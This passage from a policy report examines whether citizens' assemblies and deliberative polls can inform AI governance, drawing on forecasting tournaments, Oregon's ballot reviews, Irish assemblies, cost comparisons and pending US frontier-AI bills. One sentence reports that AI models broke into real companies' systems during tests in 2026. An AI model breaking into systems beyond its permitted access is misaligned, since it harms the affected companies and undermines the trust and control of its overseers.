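Superforecasters and experts in the tournament both underestimated how fast AI would improve, superforecasters by more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions whose answers are known. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%. Across four such measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

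This doesn't prove the worried side right about extinction. Across all 38 questions, which also covered weapons and climate technology, the two groups were about equally accurate. Participants' accuracy on these short-term questions barely correlated with their views on the long-term risks.

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI, without asking them to argue with each other. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares how panellists rated AI's likely importance in 2040, on a ten-level scale, in the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, roughly halving the gap between them. Superforecasters now expect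 AI to match top professionals at nearly all desk work in about 2047, slightly earlier than the experts, who expect it in 2050.

Agreement about when human-level AI will arrive would not settle the disagreement about extinction. After the 2022 tournament, participants also estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 assuming that human-level AI had arrived by 2070. Hadshar reports that under this assumption the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1% and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%, still six times the superforecasters' figure.

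The Forecasting Research Institute's latest expert estimates of catastrophe are no higher than those from the 2022 tournament, even though AI has advanced faster than participants expected. In the panel's survey of May and June 2026, the median expert put the chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, compared with 12% among the tournament's AI experts. Selection may explain much of the difference, since about 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members regard AI as one of the greatest threats to humanity. The choice of experts can therefore affect a panel's estimate as much as the choice of audience affected the Harvard survey.

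## Whether changes last, reach people who were not there and affect policy

Most of the deliberations described so far ended with a survey on the last day, so they can't show what participants thought a few months later. None of the AI forums appears to have published a later survey of the same people. The best evidence on how long the effects last comes from deliberations on other topics, especially one held over a weekend in Dallas in 2019 with American voters.

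### A year after Dallas

Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, 2024) surveyed the participants and the control group again in July 2020, ten months after the event, and twice more around that November's presidential election. They combined each person's answers on the 26 most polarised proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). Over the weekend, participants had moved left on four of the five subjects and right on the economy. By July, much of that movement had reversed. Participants were still some way from where they had started, but almost no lasting effect remained after the researchers adjusted for the control group's change over the same ten months.

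A similar pattern appeared over a shorter time at a 2023 event on democratic reform in the same series. Support among Republicans for letting citizens register to vote online rose from 30% to 48% during the event and had fallen to 38% three months later, so a little under half of the rise remained.

Fishkin and colleagues argue that this fading doesn't undermine a deliberative poll, because the poll is meant to find out what people think while the arguments are fresh. Participants then go home to their usual friends and news, and their memories fade. This is a fair defence of deliberation as a way of advising governments, but it is less reassuring for a politician who acts on the advice. By the next election, even the participants may have returned to their old views, and most other voters won't have changed theirs.

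The participants' voting changed more than their policy views did. In October 2020 the control group favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 3.8 points, while the participants favoured him by 28.2 points. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to what they call a civic awakening. Participants followed the campaign more closely than the control group, were more likely to think their political opinions were worth listening to, and by July 2020 were more likely to know which party controlled each house of Congress. The gain in knowledge had not appeared at the end of the weekend, so participants had apparently learned this on their own afterwards.

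An effect this large deserves some suspicion. A 24-point difference in the margin would mean that about 12 people in every 100 chose Biden instead of Trump because of a weekend a year earlier. Kalla and Broockman's best guess for ordinary campaign contact was one voter in 800, almost 100 times smaller. The people who agreed to travel to Dallas may have differed from the control group in ways that mattered more as the election approached. Fishkin and colleagues checked for this by predicting each participant's vote from their views before the event, including their opinions of both candidates. The predictions were accurate for most people and failed mainly for those with moderate policy views, especially those without a college degree. This makes a real effect more likely, though it can't rule out differences that nobody measured.

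The same team followed up its online event on climate and energy a year later, just before the 2022 midterm elections. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025) reports that taking part did not by itself strongly affect which party people wanted to control Congress. But participants who said climate was important to their vote were much more likely than other participants to want Democratic control, while in the control group there was almost no such link. The two groups did not differ in this way on crime, which the event had not covered. Deliberation may therefore have helped people connect an issue with their vote. That would be useful for AI, since few voters now rank it among their top concerns.

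These two events are among the better studied. *Small-Scale Deliberation and Mass Democracy* (van der Does and Jacquet, 2023) reviews 60 studies, published between 1999 and 2018, on whether mini-publics have long-term effects on participants or affect anyone else. It reports a few consistent results but describes most of the evidence as tentative or mixed.

### When voters read a panel's findings

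A mini-public of 24 people can't change national opinion unless other people hear about it, and they usually don't. *Climate assemblies and the public* reports low public awareness of both Climate Assembly UK and Scotland's Climate Assembly, although both had press coverage and the public broadly liked the idea of such assemblies. Most people in Britain had not heard of the GM debate either.

In 2010, Oregon began sending voters the conclusions of a small panel along with the official pamphlet on that year's ballot measures. For each Citizens' Initiative Review, 24 voters chosen to resemble the electorate spent five days questioning campaigners from both sides and independent witnesses. They then wrote a one-page statement with key findings and the best arguments for and against the measure.

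One of the first panels studied Measure 73, which proposed longer minimum sentences for repeated sex crimes and drunk driving. Support was around 70% in polls that September, but the panel opposed the measure by 21 to 3 (Gastil, 2017, *Evidence from Oregon shows that Citizens’ Initiative Reviews can improve voters’ decision-making*). The panelists had learned of consequences that even the measure's supporters had not fully considered.

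In *Evaluation Report to the Oregon State Legislature*, Gastil and Knobloch (2021) tested the panel's statement on 431 voters who had not yet voted or read the pamphlet. They randomly assigned each voter to read the statement, an official summary with the costs, an introductory letter, or nothing. Among voters who had decided, 40% of those who read the statement planned to vote for the measure, compared with 66% to 69% in the other three groups. Voters who had been undecided in August moved the most. The statement also made people less likely to give a definite yes or no at first. Only 45% of its readers did, compared with 56% of those who read nothing relevant and 74% of those who read the official summary.

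Readers seem to have responded to the arguments rather than the panel's verdict. More than half of those who read the statement in the pamphlet could not say how the panel had voted, and most of those who tried to remember got it wrong.

The measure still passed with 57% of the vote. Gastil and Knobloch combined their surveys with the result to estimate the statement's effect.

| Voters | Share of the electorate | Supported Measure 73 |
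|---|---|---|
| Unaware of the statement | 60% | 66% |
| Partly considered it | 20% | 50% |
| Read it thoroughly | 20% | 35% |

If everyone had voted like the people who were unaware of the statement, support would have been 66%, so the statement lowered support by about 9 points. These figures are rough, because people who read such statements may differ from those who don't, and *Assessing the Electoral Impact of the 2010 Oregon Citizens’ Initiative Review* (2018), the later journal article, describes some of the phone survey's results as mixed. But even half that effect would be large for a one-page statement.

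Oregon repeated the exercise in 2012, and more people took notice. Knobloch, Gastil and colleagues report in *Empowering Citizen Deliberation in Direct Democratic Elections* that 53% of voters read the statement on private casinos and 44% read the one on corporate tax refunds. In an experiment with 400 voters, those who read the tax statement correctly answered twice as many of ten factual questions as those who read nothing.

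Ireland is the usual example of mini-publics changing public opinion, though its assembly on abortion probably mattered more to politicians than to voters. In 2013 a convention of 66 citizens and 33 politicians recommended same-sex marriage, and 62% of voters approved it two years later. In 2017 a citizens' assembly voted by 64% to allow abortion without restriction as to reasons, and the next year 66% of voters chose to repeal the constitutional ban. In an exit poll for the broadcaster RTÉ, about three-quarters said they had not changed their minds about abortion in the past five years, a period that began well before the assembly met. Politicians had avoided the subject for decades and could now point to a group of ordinary citizens who had addressed it.

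Irish voters have also rejected proposals that came from mini-publics. On the day they approved same-sex marriage, 73% voted against lowering the minimum age for presidential candidates, a change the same convention had recommended. In 2024 they heavily defeated two amendments on the family and care that were based on another assembly's work, though the government had changed the wording.

Jane Suiter, Lala Muradova and colleagues tested the effect on non-participants more directly in an Irish survey experiment published in 2020. People who read a citizens' panel's statement knew more about the issue and showed more empathy for people on the other side. One possible reason is that readers trusted the panel's members. The Loop's *How minipublics can help democracy* describes survey evidence that many people see members of a mini-public as like themselves, far more than they see politicians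 that way. This fits Kahan's finding that people listen to experts who seem to share their values.

Nothing comparable exists for AI, and an assembly on AI would lack Oregon's main advantage, which is that voters read the statement because they had a ballot to fill in. The United States has no national referendums, so a panel's statement on frontier AI would reach people with no decision to make, and most would probably not read it.

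### What governments do with recommendations

The most cited figures on how often authorities adopt recommendations from public deliberation come from a 2020 report by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The report covered 289 deliberative processes but had data on what happened to the recommendations in only 55. Authorities had implemented more than half of the recommendations in 76% of those 55 processes, and none in 11%.

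The 76% leaves out processes with no record of how the government responded, and a government that followed its panel's advice is more likely to have kept one. The true share in which governments adopted most of the advice is therefore probably well below 76%, though it is at least about 15%, because the 76% represents 42 of the 289 processes. Adoption also doesn't show that a panel influenced policy, because the government may have intended to do much of what the panel advised anyway, as the Danish parliament probably did with gene technology.

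Researchers can also disagree about what counts as adoption. In 2019 President Emmanuel Macron convened 150 French citizens to propose ways of cutting emissions and promised to pass on their proposals "without filter". In 2021 the environmental news site Reporterre calculated that he had taken up 10% of their 149 proposals unchanged, weakened 37% and dropped the rest. The government, which also counted partly adopted measures, claimed a far higher figure.

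The best study of why recommendations fail covers local government in Spain. Joan Font, Graham Smith and colleagues traced 571 proposals from mini-publics, participatory budgets and other kinds of public participation. Proposals were less likely to survive if they were expensive, challenged existing policy or had little support within the local authority. Those from better-designed processes did somewhat better, but the three obstacles mattered more.

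Strong proposals on advanced AI, such as requiring government approval before a company releases a model, would be costly for powerful firms and break with existing policy, and the officials in charge may not want them. British ministers ignored much of what the public said in the GM debate, and Colorado replaced its AI act for reasons unrelated to the deliberative poll on it. An organiser can't remove these obstacles, but she can get a minister or a committee to promise in advance to answer each recommendation publicly by a fixed date. South Korea's president went further, promising to follow his panel's decision and then doing so.

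### What a changed mind costs

DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies, concedes in *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* that deliberative processes are slow, hard to scale and resource-intensive. Published budgets allow a rough cost comparison with the other formats.

Climate Assembly UK had a budget of £520,000 for 108 members in 2020. South Korea's commission on the Shin-Kori reactors had 4.6 billion won, about $4 million, for 471 participants. The figures for an awareness campaign come from 2012, when an American public health agency spent $48 million on advertisements in which former smokers described their illnesses. Researchers estimated that 78% of the country's roughly 42 million smokers saw at least one, and that an extra 1.64 million tried to quit. The outreach figures come from the Kenyan field days described above.

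| Format | Example | Cost per person | Change counted | Cost per change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' assembly | Climate Assembly UK | $6,200 | No suitable figures | Unknown |
| Deliberative poll | Shin-Kori, South Korea | $8,600 | An undecided person forms an opinion | $26,000 |
| Extension-style outreach | Kenyan field days | $9 | A farmer tries lime | $38 to $46 |
| Awareness campaign | American anti-smoking advertisements | $1.50 | A smoker tries to quit | $29 |

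The calculation for South Korea assumes that the process caused the whole fall in the share of undecided people, from 35.8% in the first survey to 3.3%:

$8,600 ÷ 0.325 ≈ $26,000

The budget also paid for the survey of 20,000 people. The Kenyan cost per change again counts only a fifth of each field day. The pound and won figures use exchange rates of the time, and none of the figures is adjusted for inflation or for price differences between countries. Costs also vary within a format. The French climate convention cost about €5.4 million, or €36,000 per member, more than six times the British figure.

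The three changes counted are not equivalent, so the last column shows orders of magnitude at best. Smokers already knew that smoking was harmful, and persuading people on a contested question is harder. If a message costs $1.50 per person and wins over one person in 800, as in Kalla and Broockman's study of general elections, each change costs $1,200. Even then, a deliberative poll costs more than 20 times as much per change if you count only the participants.

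Oregon's experience shows how much the answer depends on who else hears the result. About 1.4 million people voted on Measure 73, and 9% of them is about 126,000. Suppose that the panel had cost as much as the whole of Climate Assembly UK, or about $670,000, which is surely too high for 24 people over five days:

$670,000 ÷ 126,000 ≈ $5 per vote changed

This leaves out the cost of the pamphlet, which the state was sending to voters anyway. It also assumes that the statement caused the full 9 points. If it caused only a third of them, the cost would still be only $16. So deliberation can be a very cheap way to inform a large public if an official channel carries the findings to people who are about to decide something. Without such a channel, deliberation is far too expensive as a way of changing minds, and an organiser has to justify it by the quality of the advice it produces.

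### Should a mini-public advise on advanced AI?

Claudia Chwalisz, who founded DemocracyNext, makes the fullest case for public deliberation on AI in the organization's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance*. She argues that whether to put facial recognition in schools or let software make decisions that shape people's lives is a question about rights and justice, and that engineers have no special authority to answer it. She adds that a few private companies hold most of the expertise and are helping to write their own rules. AI is also spreading so quickly that if the public debate comes late, the companies will already have settled the norms.

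Chwalisz welcomes the experiments that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have run with public input, but doubts that they amount to oversight, because the companies set the agenda, the results don't bind them, and some exercises have screened out people who know little about AI. The Meta forums described above fit the first complaint well. She sees more promise in cities and regions, where a public body can convene an assembly on a decision it has the power to make. That suits facial recognition better than catastrophic AI risk, because no city can control what an AI developer trains.

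In June 2026, the University of Edinburgh's *Governing the Future* recommended that the UK government set up a standing citizens' assembly on AI and society. The assembly would meet repeatedly, have its own funding and hear from children, among others. The recommendation came out of a one-day event in March, where 99 people from government, health care, finance, universities and civil society worked at 13 tables. Several tables independently proposed an assembly.

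The proposal for an assembly is reasonable, but it is weak evidence that the public wants one. The 99 participants were mostly invited representatives of organisations, so the event was not a mini-public. Oliver Escobar, a professor at the university who specialises in deliberation, designed and led it. The university is also recommending itself, since the report names it as the right partner to run the assembly.

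Neither proposal specifies which decisions an assembly should make. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) addresses this by separating four jobs.

| Job | Should an assembly do it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Say what society values and how much risk it will accept | Yes | The question is about values, and there is time to think |
| Work out what went wrong in a technical incident | No | It needs speed, specialists and information that may be dangerous to share |
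| Choose the response to an emergency | Only by setting limits beforehand | Officials must act fast, but within bounds the public has approved |
| Judge afterwards whether institutions acted properly | Yes | It means comparing their conduct with agreed standards |

In 2026, AI models broke into real companies' systems during tests. Under Xiyue's scheme, an assembly could have said before such an incident when a developer must stop testing and tell the public, and could say afterwards whether the developer had done so, but it would not examine the logs.

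The division is sensible, though values and facts are harder to separate than the table makes them look. How much risk people will accept depends on what they get in return and on how likely the danger is, and experts disagree about the likelihood. An assembly can therefore leave the technical details to others, but it can't avoid the technical argument entirely.

### Briefings, experts and speed

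Critics' most practical objection is that whoever writes the briefing can steer the result. The evidence above gives this objection some support, since the scenes in the American nanotechnology briefing may well have turned people against brain implants. Oregon reduced the organisers' control by giving campaigners from both sides time to present and rebut, and by letting the panel choose witnesses from a list that the organisers drew up with both sides. Gastil and Knobloch suggested also telling panel members which side had proposed each witness. An AI assembly could copy all of this, but someone would still have to decide who the sides are, which is harder for AI than for a ballot measure with official supporters and opponents.

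In the Forecasting Research Institute's project on AI risk, the worried participants' final risk estimate was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%, so a critic can fairly ask what a balanced briefing would look like. Inviting two speakers from each camp would suggest that opinion is evenly split, which may be wrong. Choosing a panel to match the distribution of expert opinion would require the organisers to decide who counts as an expert.

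A briefing can report the disagreement without resolving it. The Oregon panel on casinos did this when it told voters, in its first key finding, that economists disagreed about the long-term effects. An AI assembly could hear why each side believes what it does, then ask which precautions would make sense if the risk were 20%, 1% or 0.1%. Several of the sceptics thought that even a 1% chance called for a serious response, so participants might agree on some measures without agreeing on the probability. This won't work for every measure, though. A pause in AI development might seem obviously right at 20% and absurd at 0.1%, and then the assembly would have to choose whom to believe.

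The most serious objection is that assemblies are slow. They take months to recruit and prepare, and an AI model that members discuss in the spring may be out of date by the autumn. Escobar argues that people need to meet slowly and face to face to think properly. This is a good reason not to rush an assembly, but it doesn't help people who need a decision next week.

Xiyue's answer is better, because an assembly that sets limits in advance doesn't have to keep up with events. A standing body would also help, since it could call on members who already know the basics. In *OpenGovHub discussion*, Davies lists five designs for global deliberation on AI, including a cheaper version of a standing body. In this design, a small expert group has money to commission discussions from existing assemblies, and could, for example, ask a standing climate assembly to consider AI's effects on the environment.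 However, members of a standing body may become less typical of the public as they learn, so organisers would need to replace them regularly.

The political theorist Cristina Lafont raises a different objection. If deliberation changes participants' minds, many people who did not take part will disagree with the result and have no reason to feel represented by it. Jacquet and Van der Does (2020), in *Deliberation and Policy-Making*, summarise her fear that mini-publics could bypass public debate and create a new elite detached from the public. Other critics add that nobody can vote a panel's members out. This objection applies much less to an assembly that only advises, since elected politicians stay responsible, than to one with the power to stop a company from releasing a model.

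Fishkin's team would answer Lafont by giving far more people the chance to deliberate, in video groups moderated by software. DemNext thinks AI facilitation removes part of what makes the exercise deliberation, because people learn to run a fair discussion by doing it. The online climate event suggests that groups moderated by software can produce real changes of opinion at a lower cost. Surveys of participants' policy views don't measure whether they also become better at arguing with each other.

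### Bills before Congress

An assembly could help the US Congress decide on proposals to regulate the most advanced AI. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three, none of which was law by 4 December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in what they require of companies.

| Proposal | Main difference |
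|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies, makes developers liable for some harms and allows limits on how fast AI capabilities grow |

These proposals differ partly over values. Should a company have to prove that a model is safe before release, or should the government have to prove that it is dangerous? How much delay in useful products would people accept for a lower chance of disaster? Who should be able to order a slowdown, and on what evidence? A few hundred Americans could discuss these questions over two weekends. Supporters and opponents of each bill could write the briefing, and a control group could answer the same surveys. Specialists, not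 the participants, should decide which tests the regulator runs.

Congress moves slowly enough for this to be possible. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect until 18 months after it became law. An organiser who began recruiting now could report to the committees of the new Congress by the summer. She should ask about the choices the bills share, because their names and details will probably have changed by then.
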